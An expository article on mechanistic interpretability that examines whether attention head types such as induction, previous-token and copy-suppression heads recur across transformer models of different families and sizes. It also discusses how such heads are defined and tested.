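# Universality of attention head types across models and scales

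## Attention heads, their types, and the idea that they recur

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Their distinguishing feature is the attention head, a small unit that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads, and large models have thousands.

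Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, have found that some attention heads do jobs simple enough to name. One kind copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word, and another attends to the word just before the current one. Heads with these jobs have turned up in many separately trained models, and universality is the hypothesis that this is not a coincidence. Most of the models that researchers have examined closely are small, and how far the findings generalise to the models people use depends partly on whether, and in what sense, the hypothesis is true.

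### How a head works

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer contains a block of attention heads, which run in parallel, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every component reads from the vector at a position and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream does no processing of its own, but early components pass results to later ones through it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's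 logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one, and a softmax turns these match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Leaving out a constant scaling factor:

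$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices matter only in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Researchers can study the two separately by recording the attention pattern in one run and freezing it in a second, which makes the head's output a linear function of what it attends to. A head's job can then be described in two short statements. A copying head, for instance, has an OV circuit that raises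 the logit of whatever token it attends to, and its QK circuit determines which tokens get copied. In a one-layer model without MLPs, 10 of the 12 heads passed Elhage and colleagues' test for copying.

Because attention weights must add up to one, a head with nothing to match still has to attend somewhere. It often attends to the first token, where the value vector is small, so the head moves almost no information. Researchers call this an attention sink. Sinks can make raw attention patterns misleading, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) corrects for them by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position.

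### The induction circuit

A single attention layer can make some use of context. If "keep" occurs earlier in a text, a head can attend to it from "in" and raise the probability of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call such patterns skip-trigrams. They are crude because what a head writes depends only on the token it attends to, so a head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

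Two layers allow something much more powerful. Suppose a text contains A B and later A again, and the model has to predict the next token.

In a sequence A B … A, a *previous-token head* in an early layer attends from B to A and writes a vector into B's residual stream encoding that A came before B. An *induction head* in a later layer forms a query for A at the second A. Its key at B encodes A because it draws on the previous-token head's output, so the query matches at B rather than at the first A. The induction head has a copying OV circuit, so attending to B raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the first head's output enters the second through its keys.

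The behaviour does not depend on which tokens A and B are. When Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. For GPT-2 small, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists previous-token heads L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5 (L2H5 is head 5 in layer 2, counting from zero), which feed induction heads L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10.

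The previous-token head must come first because a head in the first layer builds its keys from token embeddings and positions, so its key at B can encode B but not A. Another head in the same layer cannot supply information about A, because heads in a layer all read the same input, not each other's outputs.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They measure a model's size as the number of heads $h$ times the embedding dimension $m$ times the bits of numerical precision $p$. To solve the induction task on texts of length $n$, a one-layer model needs $hmp$ to grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer model can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension, and precision that grows only as $\log n$.

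The proof uses a two-player game. Alice holds $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them. Alice must send a single message without knowing which bit he wants, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long. The proof combines both players' data into one text, where Alice's bits fill every second position and Bob puts a token before each one: "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others. The text ends in "?", so the correct induction completion is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, what Alice's tokens contribute to a head does not depend on the tokens beside them. Alice could therefore send their whole contribution in a message of roughly $hmp$ bits, and Bob could finish the calculation. Since the message must be at least $k$ bits long, $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$. A previous-token head in a layer below would break this argument, because Alice's positions would then contain information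 about Bob's tokens.

A lower bound of this kind does not show what happens in ordinary training, but experiments are consistent with it. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) trained tiny models on artificial text in which each trigger token was always followed by the same token within a sequence, but by different tokens in different sequences. Two-layer models predicted the token after a trigger with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same across sequences and 95% when they varied, compared with about 55% for one-layer models. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for induction heads that match on the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$.

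All this assumes standard attention. Olsson and colleagues modified the architecture so that each head's key became a learned blend of the keys at the current and previous tokens. One-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, then learned to predict late tokens in a text much better than early ones. The circuit therefore needs a key that depends on two neighbouring tokens, which models usually get by stacking two layers. Elhage and colleagues also mention a second algorithm, available to models that add position vectors to the residual stream, so two heads can show the same induction behaviour through different mechanisms.

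### Other types of head

Several other types perform some variation on copying. *Duplicate-token heads* attend from a token to its earlier occurrence, marking it as a repeat. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) examines three sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and distinguishes these heads from *Bloom filter heads*, which test whether a token has occurred before without completing any pattern. *Concept copier heads* handle words that span several tokens. They attend to the last token of the next word, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the next token, as *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* illustrates in Llama-2-7b. *Retrieval heads* fetch relevant material from elsewhere in the context. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which masking the 50 most influential retrieval heads cut performance on step-by-step reasoning tasks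 by up to half. *Function-vector heads* carry a compact encoding of a task, such as "give the opposite", that is demonstrated by examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds them mostly distinct from induction heads.

Successor heads promote the next item in an ordered series. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that raise the logit for "Tuesday" when they attend to "Monday", and that do the same for months, numbers and letters.

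*Copy-suppression heads* reduce a model's tendency to repeat words from the context. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers push towards repeating "love". A copy-suppression head responds by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced this mechanism in one GPT-2 small head, L10H7, and attributed 76.9% of that head's effect on ordinary web text to it.

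The remaining types come from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that accounts for most of the model's performance on this task. Duplicate-token heads, helped by previous-token and induction heads, detect that "John" occurs twice. *S-inhibition heads* (S for the repeated subject) read that signal and steer the attention of later heads away from "John". *Name-mover heads* then attend to the remaining name and copy it. The circuit also includes *negative name movers*, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and *backup name movers*, which are mostly inactive until the regular ones are disabled. L10H7 is one of the negative name movers, so McDougall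 and colleagues in effect explained its odd behavior on IOI as an instance of what it does on text in general.

### How researchers test what a head does

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not whether the model relies on that head. The simplest intervention for testing this is *ablation*, which means switching the head off and measuring how much the model's performance drops. The crudest version sets the head's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found this noisy, since later components may depend on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept information about the sentence's grammar but removed information about which name appeared twice. Removing almost any heads does some damage, so a fair test also removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers,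 as a matched-random control.

Ablation can also understate a head's importance. If backup heads take over, or a copy-suppression head has less to suppress once the copying stops, the output barely changes. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this self-repair in the IOI task to the two negative heads.

*Activation patching* swaps information rather than deleting it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations in one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If copying an activation from the first run into the second shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

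Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which narrows the swap to chosen connections. The experimenter replaces what head X sends directly to head Y, keeps the other heads from relaying the change, and watches the output. Working backwards from the final logits, the experimenter can ask which heads feed the name movers, and which heads feed those. *The Same But Different* (2024) calls this the most widely accepted technique in the field but notes that on its own it only identifies which heads are important. Learning what those heads do requires studying their attention patterns and OV circuits.

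### The universality hypothesis

The idea that such parts recur comes from research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks. The third was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activity that tracks some property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They called the claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which proved badly wrong.

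"Zoom In" describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, appeared in four image models of different design, and some low-level features formed again in models trained on a different set of photographs. The paper also sets a higher standard for later work, which is to characterise the features in several models and then show that the same weights connect them. Correlated activity is weak evidence, since a fur detector and a dog detector fire on many of the same pictures.

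Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries from model to model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared this second case to studying anatomy in a world where every species had an unrelated body. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and researchers must learn others from scratch.

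Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, named two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks trained on algebra problems supported the weak version but not the strong one.

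Weak and strong universality differ widely for attention heads. If every language model had induction heads fed by previous-token heads, but their number, location and tasks varied from model to model, weak universality would be true and strong universality false. A researcher studying a new model would then know which heads to look for, but not where they were or what else they did. Gould and colleagues claim only weak universality for successor heads, which they found in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

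Universality matters in practice mostly because it affects where researchers should spend their effort. Wang and colleagues needed a detailed study to explain how one small model completes one kind of sentence. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, insights from such studies will transfer to the models in use, and that if it fails, the field should shift to automated methods that work on large models directly. Gould and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Universality also matters for safety, because Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering might help anticipate the problems of powerful models that have not yet been built, which would require some findings from current models to apply to future ones.

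Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, even between models with the same architecture and training data. L5H5 is an induction head in GPT-2 small, but that gives no reason to expect one at L5H5 in a retrained copy. A claim that the head recurs therefore needs a standard other than position for what counts as the same head.

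## When two heads in different models count as the same type

Researchers have used four kinds of evidence to decide a head's type: where it attends on a diagnostic input, what its weight matrices compute, what the model does worse when the head is removed, and how the head behaves on ordinary text. All four agree for some heads but not for many others, so the number of heads of a given type that a model appears to have depends on which kind of evidence researchers use. Induction heads are the clearest example, because the researchers who named them gave two definitions.

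### Two definitions of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues defined induction heads by mechanism: a QK circuit that matches the current token against a previous-token head's output, and an OV circuit that copies. Matching and copying both leave a trace in the weights. Each corresponds to a matrix that relates tokens to tokens, and if the matrix mostly relates a token to itself, its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ tend to be positive. A convenient summary is

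$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 when every eigenvalue is positive and −1 when every eigenvalue is negative. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, all the induction heads sat in the extreme corner where both matrices score high. They did not think this was a perfect test for copying, but it agreed with what they saw by inspecting the heads.

This kind of analysis becomes much harder once a model has MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues switched to a definition based on behaviour. They used random tokens because in real text a cruder head could pass by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next. Their test has two scores, both averaged over ten examples:

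- For prefix matching, they repeat a string of 25 random tokens four times and measure the share of attention that goes to the tokens an induction head should attend to.
- For copying, they take 25 random tokens and compute how much the head directly raises each token's logit. They then work out what share of the total increase goes to the token the head is attending to, and rescale this so that 1 means only that token gains and −1 means only other tokens do.

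Olsson and colleagues found that these scores correlate well with the corresponding measurements on the weights in small attention-only models, but they had no comparable check for large models. Papers that report induction heads in models with billions of parameters almost always identify them by behaviour.

A head can meet the behavioural definition of an induction head without having the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of pointer arithmetic, the second algorithm that Elhage and colleagues had mentioned. An earlier duplicate-token head attends from the current token to its previous copy and retrieves that copy's position. The induction head receives this information through its query instead of its keys, and attends to the position after the copy.

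The explainer *Induction heads* notes that some architectures use positions only when computing attention patterns, which leaves no position for the earlier head to copy. It adds that models seem able to work out positions again, but its author knew of no evidence that any model builds induction heads from these recovered positions. Pythia and Llama models apply position only to queries and keys, so an induction head in GPT-2 and one in Pythia could have identical scores but work differently.

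I am not aware of a case in the other direction, and there is little reason to expect one.

The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that any head with the two-part mechanism will also pass the behavioural test.

Even in a two-layer model, the previous-token circuit only partly explains how induction heads work. Researchers at Redwood tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference, and measures how much performance remains. They started with roughly the account given by Elhage and colleagues, who had presented the circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that they never reached a fully specific explanation. The heads used many more paths than the simple circuit, and some appeared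 to match on more than one preceding token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models with MLPs.

A strict mechanistic definition would exclude many heads that perform the same function, while a behavioural definition groups together heads that may perform it through different mechanisms. The behavioural definition is more practical for comparing models, since researchers can apply it to any model they can run. It supports the claim that the same function recurs across models, which is closer to weak universality than to strong.

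### Whether an induction head has to copy

Prefix matching is easier to measure than copying, so some researchers use it alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice by citing earlier pruning experiments. When researchers removed the weakest copying heads first, the model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the first removals. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying score does little to distinguish induction heads from other heads.

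*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives a reason to test a head's output as well as its attention. The study traces induction heads back to the training examples that strengthened them, and its search worked less well with a score based only on prefix matching than with one that covered the whole head. Olsson and colleagues also found a small number of heads, in their models with more than 16 layers, that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores. A test of attention alone would count these as induction heads, although they lower the logit of the token that an induction head would raise.

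Classifying heads by prefix-matching score alone may not cause many errors in practice, because the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores are also the most likely to have positive copying scores. But it misclassifies heads whose effect is reversed, and copying scores take little compute, so it seems better to also require at least a positive copying score.

Requiring a high copying score would be too strict. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that attends from a word in one language to the matching place in a translation. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20, compared with a copying score of 0.89 for a head in the same model that does literal copying. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process the translation head's output before it affects the prediction. The copying score would not capture this because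 it measures only direct effects on logits.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses a head's weights, without any test input, to compute a number, ρ, that reflects how strongly those weights interact with rotary position encoding, the scheme that Pythia and Llama use. Induction heads match on content regardless of its position, so they should have low ρ. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads always fell within the lowest 7–30% of ρ values. Many other heads also have low ρ, however. A low value shows that a head could do induction, so the measure can narrow a search but cannot assign a type.

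### Ablation and ordinary text

Ablation shows whether a model depends on a head, but not what the head does. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 2,000 artificial sequences. Each had 256 tokens, with a random pair A B somewhere in the filler and A again at the end. The model predicted B in 4.05% of cases. Removing three induction heads cut this to 0.25%, and removing eight other heads, all previous-token heads, cut it to zero. By this measure alone, the previous-token heads would count as the better induction heads, but they matter because the induction heads depend on their output.

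Self-repair causes the opposite error, making an important head look dispensable. A characteristic attention pattern doesn't guarantee a causal role either. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), removing the heads in Pythia 1B that attended like name movers made the model slightly better at the IOI task. So ablation is useful as a second test, after a researcher has some independent reason to think a head is of a given type.

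Random-token tests also have a weakness, because random tokens bear little resemblance to the model's training data. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that some heads may do complicated processing on real text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave them nothing else to use. The translation head may be an example, as may a head that Olsson and colleagues tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. That head put about 65% of its attention from each colon on earlier lines of the correct category, and it also passes the random-token test.

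In GPT-2 small, the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 all rank in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying, so *Some common confusion about induction heads* classes all four as induction heads in the behavioural sense. But in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the induction heads help detect the repeated name, while the name movers copy the other name.

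The random-token test may also miss relevant heads. In a reply to a comment on the essay, its author described an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant context a head receives with text from an unrelated document. Some heads depended heavily on that context but had low induction scores, and it was unclear what they were doing.

Testing on ordinary text avoids this problem but yields a less tidy classification. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* compares each head's attention with the attention predicted from the tokens' identities and how often they occur together. Induction heads depart from that prediction because their attention depends on an earlier pattern in the text. Another group of heads in the study has induction scores from 0.15 to 0.45, between induction heads and the heads that token statistics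 explain completely. These heads respond to earlier patterns without copying them exactly, and whether they count as induction heads depends on the cutoff chosen.

### Where to draw the line

Xu's method for drawing it compares a head's attention to a target position with what it would be if the head spread its attention evenly. With $T$ tokens in the text and $k$ target positions, the selectivity is

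$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the one target token in a 256-token text. The baseline is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the selectivity is 51×.

Xu computes this for six patterns: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, attention to the current token, and attention to the few tokens just before the previous one. A head belongs to the class where it scores highest, as long as that score is above 30×. To count as part of the induction circuit, a head must score 50×. The cut-off for the previous-token circuit is 100×, because previous-token scores run much higher. For 256-token texts, these three cut-offs correspond to about 12%, 20% and 39% of a head's attention.

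Some of the published numbers do not fit this formula. With 256 tokens and one target, a head that puts all its attention on the target scores 255×, yet Xu gives one previous-token head in Pythia 1B a selectivity of almost 100 million. The most likely explanation is that the code divides by the average attention the head actually gives to the other positions, which is how the paper describes its calculation for a smaller model. That ratio grows without limit as the head's attention to the other positions approaches zero. Dividing this way also changes the cut-offs. The head with 0.2 of its attention on the target would score 64×, and about 0.16 would be enough to reach 50×.

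Selectivity also rises with the length of the text. The same 0.2 would give a selectivity of about 205× in a text of 1,024 tokens, so cut-offs from studies that use different lengths are not comparable. Trott used no baseline in his study of previous-token heads, and averaged the share of attention that each head gave to the previous token. He reports that his results on when these heads form held up under other measures, but those on where they are located did not.

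Xu chose the 50× cut-off using Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it eliminated the model's ability to do induction. Xu then checked it on three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. For each model, Xu lowered the cut-off in steps, removing more heads each time, until accuracy on the artificial sequences stopped falling. Xu also estimated a noise floor by measuring attention to randomly chosen positions 500 times per model, and counted the heads whose induction selectivity exceeded the 99th percentile of those measurements.

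| Model | Heads in total | Above the noise floor | At 50× or more | Cut-off where accuracy stops falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 25.8% (33 heads) | 3 heads | 10–30× (11 to 6 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 4.7% (12 heads) | 3 heads | 100× (2 heads) |
| OLMoE | 256 | 27.3% (70 heads) | 4 heads | 30–50× (4 heads) |

At the 50× threshold, the three models look alike, with three or four induction heads each. At the noise floor, their counts differ by a factor of almost six. Both counts are valid, but the noise floor includes any head that attends to the induction position more than chance would predict, while the 50× threshold includes only heads that specialize in induction. A paper that reported only the 50× count could easily present it as a universal constant.

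The rule for assigning heads to classes matters as much as the number. Xu gave a single type to each of the 80 heads in Pythia 410M that ranked highest on a separate measure of specialisation, and only one was an induction head. Screening all 384 heads for induction selectivity of at least 50× found 11. Part of the difference comes from attention sinks, which make many heads score highest for the first token and lower for any other function. L11H14, for instance, scores 287× for the first token and 124× for induction, and removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test.

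The ablation results behind the last column of the table are less solid than they look because the intact models did poorly on the task. OLMo 1B got 20 of the 2,000 sequences (1%) right, and only one after its two sharpest induction heads were removed. Pythia 1B's accuracy was 4.05% when intact, but in the control, removing 11 random heads from the same layers left it between 0.65% and 36%, depending on which heads were chosen. Xu could not find out why. A test on web text is somewhat reassuring, at least for OLMoE. At positions where the next word had already appeared in the text, removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

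### Trott's five axes

All of these tests concern what a head does. Trott asks more generally in what respects a finding about one model might hold for another, where a "model" means a particular architecture, set of starting weights and training dataset. He takes his approach from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by their genes, function, timing and connections even though individual nervous systems vary. He proposes five axes along which heads in two models might correspond:

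- Functional: both heads meet the same definition of a function, wherever they sit.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training, for example after about 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head reads from a previous-token head.
- Configurational: their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

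Trott considers induction heads promising because they do well on the first four. He says that they share a relational structure by definition, since they belong to induction circuits. That is true under the mechanistic definition. But under the behavioural definition, a GPT-2 head that uses pointer arithmetic also counts as an induction head, even though it has a different partner, so researchers have to check in each model whether induction heads correspond relationally.

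Trott thinks only the functional axis is strictly necessary. He draws a comparison to evolutionary biology, where different systems often reach the same result in different ways. If two heads do the same thing, it would be odd to call them different types just because one formed later in training or sits in a deeper layer. Two heads that do different things do not seem to be the same type in any useful sense, even if they sit at the same depth.

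One objection is that the other axes are then superfluous, since only function matters. Trott replies that they help describe how models differ. It is informative to learn that two heads do the same job but form at different times, especially if something else about the models explains the gap. Agreement on several axes also makes it more likely that the functional match is real, which matters more because function is hard to establish. Trott's study identifies previous-token heads by their attention alone, which he calls necessary but not sufficient for showing what they do. If a head with that attention pattern also forms when previous-token heads usually form and feeds an induction head, the combined evidence is much stronger than the pattern by itself.

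Trott also considers whether researchers need generalisation at all. He accepts that it would not matter if interpretability only aimed to describe individual models, but thinks that most of the field is looking for universal circuits. Another objection is that automated tools will soon map every new model directly. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the maps, and that being able to predict which models share a mechanism is a sign of scientific progress. This is a good defence of the theory, but most of the practical objection remains, because someone who can easily map the model they care about has little need to extrapolate from a different one.

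Another objection is that Trott's test case is too easy, since previous-token heads are simple and he compared only Pythia models. Trott agrees that it is easy but says he intended this, because if heads did not correspond even there, they would be unlikely to correspond in more complicated cases. The last objection is that developers rarely release multiple training runs or intermediate checkpoints, though Pythia and OLMo 2 are partial exceptions. Trott thinks the problem is worse, because existing models reflect research and commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. Studies of function or position need only a finished model, so they can cover many more model families than studies of development.

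## Induction and previous-token heads in models of different families and sizes

Researchers have searched more models for induction heads than for any other type of head, and have found them in almost every multi-layer transformer they tested. There is less evidence that models depend on these heads, particularly for larger models.

Olsson and colleagues ran the first broad survey in 2022, following 34 transformers through training and scoring their heads for prefix matching at successive checkpoints. The models fell into four series: attention-only models with one to six layers, models of the same depths with MLPs, six "full-scale" models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and models with the blended keys that let a single layer do induction. Every model with more than one layer developed induction heads, which appeared abruptly within the first few billion tokens of training.

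This is good evidence that size makes little difference to whether induction heads form, at least up to 13 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of variation, because Anthropic trained all 34 models, once each, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The only test of different data was an extra set of small models trained solely on internet books, which developed in the same way.

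Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads might perform most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their evidence was weaker for larger models. In small models they could remove heads one at a time, and in the attention-only ones almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no ablations for the full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each removal means running the larger model again. For those models, their evidence was mostly that induction heads formed in the same window in which in-context learning jumped, based on only about 15 checkpoints per model. They noted that other heads that build on earlier layers might form at the same time and contribute to in-context learning.

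Later results partly justify that caution. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* covers 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt the 500th-versus-50th-token measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank with size. When models had to learn a task from ten examples in the prompt, the two types mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model. Above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Induction heads therefore recur across these sizes, but their role changes.

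### Wider surveys of open models

Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* extended the search to about 40 open-source models, some of which he had trained for interpretability research. He ran each model on a repeated string of random tokens and measured each head's average attention to the position where an induction head should attend. He plotted the results as a heatmap for each model, with one cell per head. The method is easy to apply to any model, but it tests only attention, not copying. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Tom Lieberum tested copying as well and found candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models.

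Induction heads also appear in newer model families. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* surveys all 208 heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The strongest induction head, L15H0, has an induction score of 0.94. When the heads are ranked by how far their attention departs from what token statistics predict, L15H0 is third, and three other induction heads are in the top fifteen. This ranking does not use the induction score and was not designed to find induction heads.

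*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts seven induction heads among the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each scored in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying. About 51 heads are in the top 5% on each score, so two or three would be in both by chance if the scores were independent. Seven is more than that, but a percentile cut-off provides little evidence that induction heads recur across models, since some heads are in the top 5% of any model. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* has the same limitation because it treats the top 2% of heads by induction score as each model's induction heads.

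Induction heads also appear with multi-head latent attention, a variant that saves memory by computing keys and values from a shared compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that five of the 192 heads in one such model are induction heads, all in the same layer, with previous-token heads in earlier layers. The test for induction heads used short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, so cruder heads that attend to plausible next words could have passed it.

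There is less evidence from languages other than English. *The Same But Different* compares the English-only GPT-2 small with a Chinese-only model of the same architecture, distilled from CPM-Generate. Both complete the IOI task with circuits that contain previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. So does the multilingual BLOOM-560M, in either language. The English and Chinese models had no training text in common, so their similarity is better evidence of universality than another survey of English models would be, but the comparison covers only two languages and one task.

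Induction can extend to tokens that are not text. SpiritLM is a version of Llama-2-7B that also processes speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested it on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two, and found a similar distribution of prefix-matching heads each time, though their scores varied. This suggests that the matching is general enough to work on a new vocabulary, but it is not an independent case of induction heads forming, because SpiritLM inherited its text abilities from Llama.

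### Whether models need their induction heads

These surveys mostly identify heads without testing whether the model relies on them. Xu tested this in seven model configurations, ranging from 51 million parameters to OLMoE, which has 7 billion and is the only mixture-of-experts model in the set. The study involves four datasets: TinyStories, the Pile (a mixed corpus), and two collections of web text, FineWeb and DCLM.

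Xu's procedure has three steps. The first ranks heads by how much their output varies with the input. Xu runs a head on 2,000 sequences, stacks its outputs into a matrix, and computes the singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly the outputs spread in each direction. The participation ratio is then

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

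This measure is close to 1 if the head writes in the same direction whatever the text, and higher if its output depends on content. Xu adds up the excess over 1 across training, so heads that stay content-dependent for a long time rank highest. The second step screens heads for a particular attention pattern, using the selectivity cut-offs described earlier. The third step removes the heads that pass and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers and from removing every head in those layers. In models with about a billion active parameters, the first step mostly finds early-layer heads unrelated to induction, so finding the circuit depends mainly on the second step.

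The table shows accuracy on Xu's artificial A B … A sequences.

| Model | Training data | Total heads | Heads removed | Accuracy intact | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M (a reproduction) | FineWeb | 144 | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 160M | Pile | 144 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% | not given |
| Pythia 410M | Pile | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0% | not given |
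| Pythia 1B | Pile | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | DCLM | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0% | 1.30% |

Xu's results do not quite support the conclusion that a circuit of 3 to 6 induction heads is causally necessary in every model tested. Xu had to remove 11 heads from Pythia 410M, and three of the six heads removed from GPT-2 124M were previous-token heads. The 51-million-parameter model is missing from the table because it was too small for the induction test, so Xu instead tested it on retrieving a secret code stated earlier in the prompt. In one training run, the four heads responsible for retrieving the code were in the first layer, where a standard head cannot do induction. The codes came from a fixed list of 512, so these heads could presumably recognise a code directly.

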